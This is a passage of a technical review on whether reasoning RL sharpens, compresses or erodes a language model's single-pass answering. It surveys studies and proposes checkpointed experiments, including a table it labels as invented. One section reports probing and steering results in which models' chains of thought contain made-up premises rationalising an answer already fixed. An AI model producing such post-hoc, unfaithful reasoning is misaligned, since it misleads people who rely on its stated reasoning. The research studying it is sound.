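| Every second step | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Answer only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

RL produced an accurate and brief model when it started from the late checkpoint, but it failed when it started from the early one. Tsilivis and colleagues explain that the early model had not yet learned the medium-length format. The rewards may also explain why it didn't just write out every step, since the penalty cuts the reward advantage of full working over guessing from 0.50 to 0.13.

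In the successful run, RL increased the use of a shorter format that the model had already learned by imitation, so the model didn't have to discover how to merge the steps. This experiment doesn't test the harder question for amortisation, which is whether a length penalty can produce merges that no training text demonstrates.

### How much fits into one pass

Even ideal training can't compress every chain of reasoning into an immediate answer. For a given task, He and colleagues define the *ceiling* as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. They prove that no transformer, however it was trained, can score above the ceiling if its chain is replaced by something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or the question repeated. The bound also covers models trained to internalise their chains, because they answer in one pass.

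Their main example is the word problem of A5, the set of 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron (a solid with 20 triangular faces) looking unchanged. The task is to apply a list of these rotations in order and name the single rotation that has the same effect. Order matters, so the network can't just count how often each rotation appears. For long lists, the ceiling on accuracy is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This limit depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

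The theorem concerns lists of growing length, so it doesn't rule out handling a short list in one pass. Nor does it rule out ordinary multiplication, which circuits of fixed depth can do. He and colleagues measured the practical limit by training small transformers without chains of thought and giving them the correct running result at every position. Networks with 2 layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. By that measure, a sequence like "161, then 113" is well within the depth of a modern model.

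Their other experiments suggest that networks rarely use this depth unless training specifically teaches them to. Models with 4 layers that had learned to write the running result after every rotation solved every list of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced their chains, they did no better than guessing even on lists of 8, although models of the same design could follow about 30 rotations without a chain. Thousands of training steps with written chains had apparently not compressed any of the work into internal computation. However, filler is unfamiliar input for these models, so they may have had some ability that they couldn't access in this test. A recovery test could check this.

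He and colleagues also trained models to write only every k-th running result. Even with k = 2, where each pass has to combine only two rotations, the models did no better than guessing. Four layers can combine far more than two rotations, so the failure must come from learning rather than depth. This fits the parity results and the need to delete steps gradually in Deng and colleagues' method.

The small models still depended on their chains after RL. Trained with GRPO and two similar methods on lists of 32 rotations, they scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them. Large models showed the same dependence. On the rotation test described earlier, which puts this problem into words, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on lists of four with its chain and 1% with filler. It did just as badly without a chain on a version of the task in which order doesn't matter, where the ceiling is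 100%. Its developers had little reason to train it on either task, so this is better evidence of how much unused depth a model can have than of the effect of RL.

The Qwen3 checkpoints that He and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics are more relevant, and they show no sign of amortisation. When forced to answer MATH problems with an empty thinking block, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 29.7% after 25 training steps and 21.8% after 425. The first score comes from only 64 problems, so the difference could be chance. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3 points between its two checkpoints, but this may mean very little, because an 8-billion-parameter base model trained with random rewards varied between 30.0% and 33.6% over six checkpoints.

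These runs were also poorly suited to detecting compression. The reward did not depend on length. Accuracy with the full chain fell too, from 89% to 57% in the smaller model and from 85% to 78% in the larger one, so the later checkpoints don't represent successful training. There is no score from before RL began, so any gain in the first 25 or 45 steps would be missed.

### Answers that exist before the chain

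If a model has absorbed its reasoning steps, its answer should be present in its activations before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects after writing a chain of thought. Cox and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the chain to predict the model's eventual answer.

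They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.98 for all five models on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behaviour. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction while the model wrote its reply often reversed the answer. The chain then sometimes contained a made-up premise that supported the new answer, and sometimes contained true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

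These models had often settled on an answer before they began to reason, but that doesn't mean they had compressed any reasoning, because they may never have needed it. On the social questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87.0% without a chain of thought and 86.4% with one. A single checkpoint can't show amortisation, which is a change during training from needing the steps to not needing them.

The probe also predicts the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so it could detect a bias towards "yes" or a hunch based on one word in the question just as easily as the result of a calculation. The early answer was not always final, either. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought on anachronism questions with one that implied the opposite answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

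Logical deduction is the most useful of the four subjects here, because the chain of thought helped most on it and there were real steps to compress. The probes were weakest on it, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88. So the probes detected early answers best on questions that needed little working.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its answers were considerably harder to predict before the chain on every subject except anachronisms, and steering its activations rarely changed them. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of the deciding computation within the chain. Amortisation predicts the opposite, but the study compared different model families and had no checkpoint from before GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning training. The probe was also applied at only one position, so it would miss an answer that forms a few tokens into the chain.

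## Direct answering lost through disuse

The atrophy hypothesis is that a model gets worse at answering without written steps after thousands of updates spent writing them out. Forced-answer scores in He and colleagues' study fell slightly between checkpoints, though chance could explain the drop. The name "atrophy" is misleading because it compares the way a neural network could lose a skill to a muscle wasting away from disuse.

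### Unused weights stay where they are

Disuse alone can't make a model lose the ability to answer directly, because a network's weights keep their values until an update changes them. If a weight's gradient is zero throughout training, plain gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

Weight decay is a partial exception. Many optimisers have this setting, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the weight was useful:

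*new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + usual update*

Here λ is the strength of the decay and η is the learning rate, which is typically very small in RL. With η at 0.000001 and λ at 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink an unused weight by about 0.01%, which is unlikely to matter. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how much models forget during fine-tuning. They tried changing the weight decay, saw no significant effect and left it at zero, yet some of their models still forgot a great deal.

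Disuse matters because damage to direct answering can build up when training doesn't correct it. If training included questions the model had to answer without written reasoning, an update that made those answers worse would raise the loss on those questions, and later updates would repair the damage. Reasoning RL has no such questions to trigger the repair.

### Three kinds of loss

People use "atrophy" for at least three different problems. One is forgetting, in which training on chains moves weights that direct answers also use, in directions that have nothing to do with direct answers. The earlier first-order formula for D, the log-probability of the right direct answer, needs another term to show why this would do harm:

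*ΔD ≈ ⟨∇D, Δθ⟩ + ½ ⟨Δθ, H Δθ⟩*

H is a table of second derivatives that describes how D curves as the weights change. If the drift is unrelated to direct answers, the first term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it roughly cancels over many questions. The second term doesn't cancel if earlier training left the weights near a peak for direct answering, because moving away from a peak in any direction lowers D. This term grows with the square of the distance the weights move. If some amount of drift lowers D by 0.1, twice as much lowers it by 0.4, which reduces a 30% chance of answering 113 to about 20%.

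In interference, the first term is negative because the same changes that improve the chains make direct answers worse, as in the last row of the toy model's table. This decline starts with the first training step and grows as the model gets better at chains. It should also appear across runs with different random seeds, whereas the effects of aimless drift would vary by question and by run.

In an access failure, the model can still do the calculation, but it does badly when forced to answer directly because it has learned to begin with steps. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model used to give 113 a probability of 30% and words that begin an explanation, such as "First", a total of 10%. If RL raises that total to 70% and scales all other probabilities down by the same factor, 113 falls to 10%. 113 is still more probable than 103 by the same ratio as before, but a test that takes the most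 probable token may now record "First" and mark the question wrong.

These losses would respond differently to repair by fine-tuning on direct answers.

| Kind of loss | Practice on unrelated questions | Practice on the lost skill | Effect of repair on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Helps little | Restores it | Small |
| Interference | Helps little | Restores it | Accuracy with a chain falls |
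| Access failure | Restores it quickly | Restores it quickly | Small |

The recovery test described earlier can identify an access failure, but it can distinguish forgetting from interference only if the tester also tracks accuracy with a chain during the repair. Even then, a large network may have room to store both skills separately, so an easy repair doesn't rule out interference. Mixing a few direct questions into the RL would probably be enough to prevent forgetting, but with interference, training either skill would keep weakening the other throughout training.

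### How much reinforcement learning forgets

There is much better evidence on how RL affects skills in general than on how it affects direct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. They rewarded the GRPO models only for success, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. For mathematics, the supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. Because settings such as the learning rate affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

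Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as RL improved the model at the new task, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's replies to the *new* task had moved from the original model's. They measured this distance by the KL divergence:

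*KL = Σ π₀(reply) log [π₀(reply) ÷ π(reply)]*

where π₀ is a reply's probability under the original model and π its probability after training. For example, if a model starts with two equally likely replies, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51.

The most thorough test of the relationship used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. After further training on the digits alone, the network was tested for how much it had forgotten about the clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

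The digit task also shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. RL rewarded every even digit equally as an answer for an even number, so the network could keep its existing preferences among them. One version of supervised fine-tuning instead required "0" for every even number, which forced a larger change for no gain in accuracy. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point, the network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with RL. RL therefore protects against forgetting only through its tendency to make small changes to what the model says.

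Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL preserves skills because it changes few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' results weaken this explanation. In their runs, most weights seemed unchanged only because 16-bit precision had rounded the small updates away. With 32-bit precision, the updates were no longer limited to a few weights, and the models performed identically to the 16-bit ones.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with RL on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles forgot less than models trained on the same tasks with supervised fine-tuning. Removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The advantage came from training the model on its own recent replies. Fine-tuning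 on correct replies collected once at the start still caused considerable forgetting, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

Chen and colleagues also built a simulation in which RL does not always have this advantage. They represented a model's replies as one or more bell curves and measured how much overlap with an old task the model lost while learning a new one. With a single curve, which had to move away from the old task, RL lost slightly more overlap (0.70) than supervised fine-tuning (0.64). With a separate curve for each task, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12, while RL moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact. Direct answering could resemble either case, depending on how much of its computation it shares with written reasoning.

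### Why stable benchmarks may not protect direct answers

Neither study set out to measure single-pass reasoning, although some of Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks may have involved it. They ran these benchmarks with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which by default scores multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, without letting the model write anything. If they kept that default, their results are mildly reassuring about single-pass answers to questions of common sense and general knowledge, but these questions need much less calculation than 23 × 7 − 48.

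RL also changed the model's internal representations little. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how the original and trained models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The RL model scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned model 0.56. But Wikipedia paragraphs, like the benchmarks, are very different from the training questions. RL may affect forced answers to maths problems more, because it trained the model on the same kind of question.

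In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on about 47,000 maths problems. The trained model diverged from the base model by 0.084 on MATH problems and 0.019 on a test of instruction-following. Because it changed more than four times as much on the kind of problem it was trained on, a small loss on unrelated tests doesn't guarantee a small loss on direct answers to maths problems.

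Shenfeld and colleagues' small network also showed a hint of interference. At each training step, they compared the update with the direction that would increase errors on clothing fastest. Steps that caused a larger divergence tended to point closer to that direction. Some of the forgetting therefore looks like a first-order effect rather than random drift, though they say they still lack a mechanistic explanation.

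### Imitation did more damage than reasoning practice

Huan and colleagues compared their RL model with two models fine-tuned on the same maths problems. They trained one to imitate correct replies that the larger Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking on, and the other to imitate replies it wrote with thinking off. The table gives average scores in percent on four maths benchmarks and on four tests that need little reasoning: answering questions about a conversation, using common sense about time, following instructions and detecting made-up information.

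| Qwen3-14B version | Maths | Tests needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| RL | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3 | 29.0 |

The RL model improved on all four of the tests that need little reasoning, so long written reasoning does not seem to be enough on its own to wear away other skills. The model that imitated replies without thinking lost almost 17 points, even though it had practised answering directly. Its divergence from the base model was 0.372 on MATH, more than four times the RL model's. Imitating another model's text seems to have caused most of the damage here, whether or not that text included long reasoning.

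Much of that damage may be access failure. On HaluEval, the test of made-up information, the base model scored 35.7% and the two imitating models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. Guessing yes or no would give about 50%, so many of their replies probably weren't in a form that could be scored, as with Kimi-K2.5's film reviews. Huan and colleagues show how this can happen. When they asked for a short resignation email, the model that had imitated thinking filled its reply with words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", apparently because it had learned to deliberate before doing anything.

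The same problem makes the RL model's gains hard to interpret. Its score on the conversation test rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. A base model of this size can surely find more than a tenth of the answers in a passage it has just read, so RL may have taught it to reply in the expected form. These results are evidence against general damage from RL, but they don't show that RL preserves or improves single-pass reasoning.

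### Two modes in one model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model to answer both with and without a thinking block, and gives scores from several stages of that training. The largest models went through four stages. The first was fine-tuning on long chains of thought, and the second was reasoning RL on 3,995 problems. The third, called thinking mode fusion, was fine-tuning on a mixture of replies with and without thinking. The fourth was general RL on more than 20 kinds of task. The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3-32B.

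| Mode and stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, after reasoning RL | 83.8 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 91.4 |
| Thinking, after fusion | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 91.0 |
| Thinking, after general RL | 81.4 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 90.9 |
| Thinking off, after fusion | 28.5 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 86.7 |
| Thinking off, after general RL | 31.0 | 31.3 | 54.6 | 85.7 |

The table can't show whether direct answering atrophied during reasoning RL, because it has no thinking-off scores from before or after that stage. It is more informative about whether training a model to reply without thinking harms its written reasoning. Fusion did little harm, lowering the AIME score by 1.9 points and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 1.2. The developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems. If so,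 the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the two modes were in conflict.

The model could also write out steps in the thinking-off tests, since the developers allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens in both modes, and up to 38,912 on AIME.

In July 2025, Qwen released separate Instruct and Thinking models instead of hybrids. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that this improved performance on its tests of business tasks. With thinking off, the original 235-billion-parameter hybrid scored below the older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The separate Instruct model, also with 235 billion parameters, ranked first.

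Interference between the modes could explain this result, but the new models may also have had better training data or longer training. The smaller Qwen3 hybrids had also done poorly with thinking on, so the problem wasn't specific to short answers. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests several sizes of the later Qwen3.5 both with and without thinking, which suggests Qwen may have returned to hybrids.

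### A large loss with a quick repair

Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025), in *Think in Blocks*, report a much larger drop in accuracy when they taught Qwen3-8B to first output the number of reasoning blocks it would write, from zero upwards, and then write that many. They tested it on 1,000 maths problems after each stage of training.

| Stage | Accuracy | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 2.2% |
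| Fine-tuning on moderate numbers of blocks | 67.3% | 19.7% |
| Fine-tuning with zero-block and very long examples added | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 81.8% | 5.1% |
| GRPO | 85.3% | 3.8% |

The model lost 18.2 points in the first fine-tuning stage, where every example included thinking, and its total loss reached 23.9 points by the end of the second. The paper attributes the total loss to mixing replies that have no thinking with replies that have a great deal, on the grounds that switching between modes hurts performance until RL repairs it. Both kinds of reply were added only in the second stage, so mixing them accounts for at most 5.7 points.

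The model also didn't seem to have lost much mathematical skill. According to Zhu, Chen and Mao, wrong answers always contained text that repeated until the reply reached its maximum length. The share of bad cases rose by 25.6 points over the two fine-tuning stages, about as much as accuracy fell. Training on about 4,000 pairs of replies then recovered 20.2 points, and GRPO added the remaining 3.5. This quick recovery suggests that the new format had mainly disrupted the model's ability to finish a solution.

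All these scores come from a model that was free to write steps. When the researchers forced the finished model to use zero blocks, it scored 59.0%, but its correct replies still averaged 1,046 tokens, so it had evidently moved its working into the reply. They don't report a zero-block score for the original model, so the experiment can't show whether answering without thinking improved or got worse. But it does show that a change of format can cause most of a drop of more than 20 points, so a drop that size in forced answers wouldn't by itself establish that the ability to answer directly had atrophied.

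### Short answers practised again after reasoning training

Developers rarely release a model straight after reasoning RL. They usually train it further on ordinary requests, many of which call for short replies. This further training gives the model practice at answering directly, and could restore any ability lost through disuse before anyone outside the company tests the model.

Qwen3 is a well-documented case. Before the first stage, its developers removed every problem that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve without a chain of thought, so the early reasoning data left out many of the questions that suit a direct answer. The fusion stage then added replies without thinking, covering mathematics, programming, translation, factual questions and other subjects. To preserve the model's reasoning ability, the developers had the model from the reasoning RL stage generate the thinking examples,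 which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they learn from their own replies.

The smaller Qwen3 models were also trained in both modes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that they were first trained to imitate larger models' replies in each mode, and then to match a larger model's token probabilities on replies they generated themselves. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that in thinking-off mode, these models learned to respond directly after an empty thinking block. A model like Qwen3-8B has therefore already been trained on that format when researchers start an RL experiment on it.

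Other published recipes include similar stages. After reasoning RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on reasoning and general-purpose examples, then ran another round of RL on both. MiniMax gradually mixed general tasks into the reasoning RL of its M1 model. Zhipu AI trained separate versions of GLM-4.5 for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, then distilled all three into one model. That model could learn from the chat version any skill at short replies that the reasoning version had lost.

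Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly in a single pass before reasoning RL, 22% after it and 31% after the later stages. Someone who compares only the first and last checkpoints will see a one-point gain and miss that RL lowered the score by eight points. If RL had instead left the score at 30% and later training had raised it to 40%, they might wrongly credit RL with the improvement.

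Rehearsal probably doesn't restore every kind of direct answer equally well. Thinking-off replies to maths problems usually include written steps, so practising them doesn't teach the model to produce 113 immediately. Factual questions and short translations give it more practice at answering from the first token. A released model could therefore recall facts as well as it ever did but still be worse than before at silent multi-step arithmetic.

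The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also notes that, after fusion, the model could give a final answer when the developers cut its thinking short, although they had never trained it on interrupted reasoning. Training on full and empty thinking blocks was apparently enough to teach it to handle partial ones. If access to direct answers generalizes as easily, a modest amount of rehearsal could remove most access failures, and any remaining loss would more likely come from forgetting or interference.

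## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Released models go through so many training stages that their final scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning RL. A researcher can learn more by training an open model and saving checkpoints along the way, because the four hypotheses make different predictions about when direct answers should change, which questions should be affected, and what should cause the change.

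### Six points of difference

The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for direct answers. If two hypotheses have the same symbol in a row, that row doesn't distinguish them.

| | Sharpening | Amortisation | Atrophy | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rise with chain accuracy | Rise after chain accuracy | Fall, perhaps even after chain accuracy levels off | Stay flat |
| Untrained tasks | Improve if they use a practised step | Change little* | Get worse | Change little* |
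| Number of steps | Improve from one step upwards | Improve from two steps upwards | Get worse mainly on many steps | Same at any number |
| Length penalty | Makes little difference* | Brings larger and earlier gains | Reduces the loss | Makes little difference* |
| Brief fine-tuning on direct answers | Later checkpoint stays ahead* | Later checkpoint stays ahead* | Later checkpoint catches up only by practising the lost skill | Checkpoints stay level |
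| Rehearsal during RL | Beats rehearsal alone* | Beats rehearsal alone* | Equals rehearsal alone† or does worse | Equals rehearsal alone† |

If sharpening is the cause, accuracy with and without written reasoning should rise at the same time, because the same updates improve both. Gains from amortisation should come later, since a model has to write a step reliably before there is anything worth compressing. A loss from interference should grow as the written reasoning improves. Forgetting depends on how far the weights have moved, so it can continue after accuracy with written reasoning stops rising.

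Early gains in chain accuracy can be misleading because they may come partly from the model learning to finish its answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run on Qwen3-4B in which training accuracy rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150. Over the run, the share of outputs with no valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. Learning to finish an answer wouldn't help a model that must answer immediately, so it is better to compare accuracy without written reasoning with the accuracy of individual written steps.

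A sharper multiplication circuit should help on any question that needs multiplication, even in untrained tasks. Compression probably helps on fewer untrained tasks, because the network learns to merge the particular steps it has often written in sequence. Atrophy predicts losses on untrained tasks too, since training doesn't correct direct answers on any of them. That prediction is the least certain in the table, because RL might do more damage to direct answers on questions that resemble its training problems.

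The number of steps is the most useful of the six points. Suppose a network gets a single step right with probability *r*, and passes the result on to the next step correctly with probability *j*. If the errors are independent, its accuracy on a direct question with *k* steps is

*r^k × j^(k − 1)*

A one-step question has no joins, so it depends only on *r*. Sharpening raises *r*, which improves accuracy on questions of every length. Amortisation raises *j*, so it helps only on questions with more than one step. Under atrophy, *j* should fall most, because written reasoning still gives the network practice at single steps but rarely requires it to join them internally. Under the no-effect hypothesis, neither number changes.

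A length penalty pushes the model to merge steps, so it should speed up amortisation. It should also reduce atrophy, because shorter chains leave more work for each forward pass. Neither sharpening nor the no-effect hypothesis depends on chain length. The researcher should also count how often the penalised model answers without reasoning, since those answers are direct practice and would help under any hypothesis.

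The recovery test described earlier uses brief fine-tuning. A real gain should remain afterward, whether the model improved at individual steps or at combining them. If a skill has atrophied, fine-tuning should close the resulting gap only if the examples use that skill.

Rehearsal means that the RL includes some questions the model must answer immediately, without written reasoning. This will almost certainly raise direct scores, so the model should be compared with one trained only on the same direct questions. If practice with written reasoning improves direct answers, the model trained on both should score higher than the one trained on direct questions alone. If it has no effect, the two should score about the same. If it causes forgetting, rehearsal should restore most of the lost accuracy. If it interferes with direct answering, the model trained on both should score lower.

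### Six runs from one checkpoint

The experiment needs a model with open weights and a known training history. Olmo 3 is a good candidate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) describes it as the only open-weight model with both a reasoning variant and a full history of checkpoints from its later training. The researcher would start every Olmo 3 run from the same checkpoint, taken just before RL, and repeat the main runs on a second model family.

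The questions come from templates and need one to six steps. One family could be arithmetic, from 23 × 7 to expressions with six operations. Another could give a list of links, such as "A leads to F, F leads to C", and ask where a path ends. Training excludes two more families. One is word problems that use the same arithmetic, and the other is a task with no shared operations, such as putting letters in order. The templates should exclude shortcuts like multiplying by zero. Even then, the step count describes the written solution, and a network may be able to do some of the steps in parallel.

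*Select and Improve* (2026) similarly graded its problems by number of steps, with two to five in one set and six to nine in a harder one. When a model had already learned two ways of solving problems, RL helped mainly by teaching it which one to use on each problem. Better selection would raise chain accuracy without making any step more reliable, so the written solutions are worth checking for it.

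The first run is ordinary reasoning RL with GRPO. Since most of the rise may come within 150 steps, the researcher should save a checkpoint every ten steps at first and every fifty later. The run should also continue well past the apparent plateau. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short RL mostly taught a model the answer format, but 2,000 further steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, even when scoring ignored format.

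The second run adds a length penalty. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate output length, so too strong a penalty could make the chains less accurate. Any change in direct answers would then be hard to interpret. The simplest precaution is to try several strengths and keep one at which chain accuracy stays close to the first run's.

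The third run mixes in direct-answer rehearsal, with perhaps one question in ten requiring an immediate answer. The fourth run trains only on those direct questions. It is also the positive control for multi-step questions, as *Beyond Reasoning* was for factual recall. Yu and colleagues ran a version of the fourth run on puzzles.

For the fifth run, the researcher uses supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the starting model on the correct outputs from the first run. Both models practise the same written steps, but only the first model learns from rewards and from its own failures. The result depends on which model wrote the chains. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 62.6% on 500 MATH problems. Training on its own correct chains raised the score to 63.4%, while training on chains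 from its RL-trained version raised it to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% reached with RL itself.

Because the two models are about equally good when they reason in writing, any difference in their direct answers would come from the training method rather than from how well they reason in writing. The supervised model will probably forget more, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on tests of general ability by 4 to 8 percentage points.

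### Why one run should get random rewards

The sixth run is identical to the first except that a coin toss decides each reward, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. This run is worth including because random rewards can still raise a model's score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points. The score rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 24.1 when they rewarded only answers that matched a chosen wrong label.

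Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before RL, it did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. With random rewards, the share rose to as much as 95.6%. Llama and OLMo models lacked this useful habit, and random rewards did little for them or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues think random rewards favour some habits because of clipping, the rule that stops an update from pushing a token's probability past a set ratio. Without clipping, rewards and penalties should cancel out, because GRPO's advantages average zero within each group. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.90 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, but it hits the lower limit if it falls to 0.72. Clipping therefore restrains only decreases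 for such a token, and tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared and the results varied with the random seed.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. One is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH set, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that strong models gain from random rewards for other reasons.

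The starting score may also have been too low. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small changes in prompt format can substantially change the baseline scores of Qwen-Math models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that RL should at least beat a prompt with worked examples, which requires no training. This is another reason to give the starting checkpoint the same worked examples as the later checkpoints.

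None of these studies measured direct answers, but the same problem could affect them. Any RL changes the weights, makes common habits more common and gets the model used to a prompt. If direct scores rise by four points with real rewards and by three with random ones, at most one point is evidence that learning to reason correctly helped. The random-reward control has to start from the same checkpoint as the other runs, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two checkpoints responded differently to identical outputs and identical random rewards.

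### An invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are accuracies in percent at the end of each run, on 1,000 arithmetic questions for each number of steps.

| Run (invented results) | With a chain | Direct, 1 step | Direct, 2 steps | Direct, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 52 | 80 | 45 | 14 |
| Reasoning RL | 81 | 90 | 45 | 11 |
| With length penalty | 79 | 90 | 45 | 12 |
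| With direct rehearsal | 80 | 92 | 60 | 26 |
| RL on direct answers only | 55 | 88 | 56 | 23 |
| Supervised, same chains | 79 | 88 | 37 | 7 |
| Random rewards | 57 | 81 | 45 | 14 |

After reasoning RL, accuracy has risen by 10 points on one-step questions, stayed the same on two-step questions and fallen by 3 points on four-step questions. The fall is small enough that it could be chance, so it should be tested first. If 60 four-step questions went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is 30² ÷ 90 = 10, and chance would produce a value that large about once in 600 tries. Training with random rewards changed almost nothing, so neither the gain nor the loss comes merely from RL updating the weights. It would still help to check for the same pattern with two or three more seeds.

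The formula explains how the scores can move in opposite directions. One-step accuracy gives *r* directly, as 0.80 before RL and 0.90 after. For four steps, *j* is the cube root of accuracy divided by *r*⁴:

*before: (0.14 ÷ 0.80⁴)^(1/3) = 0.70*

*after: (0.11 ÷ 0.90⁴)^(1/3) = 0.55*

So single steps became more reliable, while the joins between them became less reliable. We can check this with the two-step questions, which weren't used in the calculation. The formula predicts 0.90² × 0.55, or 45%, which matches the table. If the prediction had been far off, the network would probably be using shortcuts that don't follow the written steps. Averaged over all six lengths, the formula gives about 29% both before and after RL, so a researcher who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that RL had no effect.

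The rise in *r* looks like sharpening. Suppose one-step accuracy climbed during the same 150 training steps as the accuracy of written steps, and rose by 7 points on the held-out word problems but not on the letter task. Sharpening predicts both results. Amortisation would have raised *j*, and the length penalty should then have clearly improved accuracy on four-step questions, but it was only 12%.

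The fall in *j* still needs explaining. With rehearsal, *j* stays at about 0.71, close to the 0.73 of the model trained only on direct answers, and chain accuracy is 80%, so the two skills don't seem to compete. Suppose also that 300 direct answers about capital cities leave the four-step gap at 3 points, while 300 four-step sums almost close it without lowering chain accuracy. The capital-city result would rule out an access failure as the main cause, and the result with sums would point to forgetting rather than interference. Supervised training on the same chains lowers *j* further, to about 0.49, as its effects on other skills would suggest.

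RL made this invented model better at single steps, but the model also lost some of its ability to combine them without writing, so neither "improvement" nor "atrophy" alone describes the result.

A real model might well show different results on easy and hard questions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed small chess models through 750 steps of RL. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the correct move more likely, but on harder ones it also reinforced wrong moves more often. Kim and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when models wrote out their reasoning. The RL-trained model never solved 17% of the problems that the base model had solved in only one to four of 256 attempts. They suggest that easier questions dominate the updates, because a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on training.

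### Adding the weight change one layer at a time

Scores alone can't show where in the network a change took place. One way to find out is to subtract the starting weights from the trained weights, then add the difference back to the starting model in one layer only. The starting weights must come from the exact checkpoint where RL began. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that using any other checkpoint mixes in differences that existed before RL.

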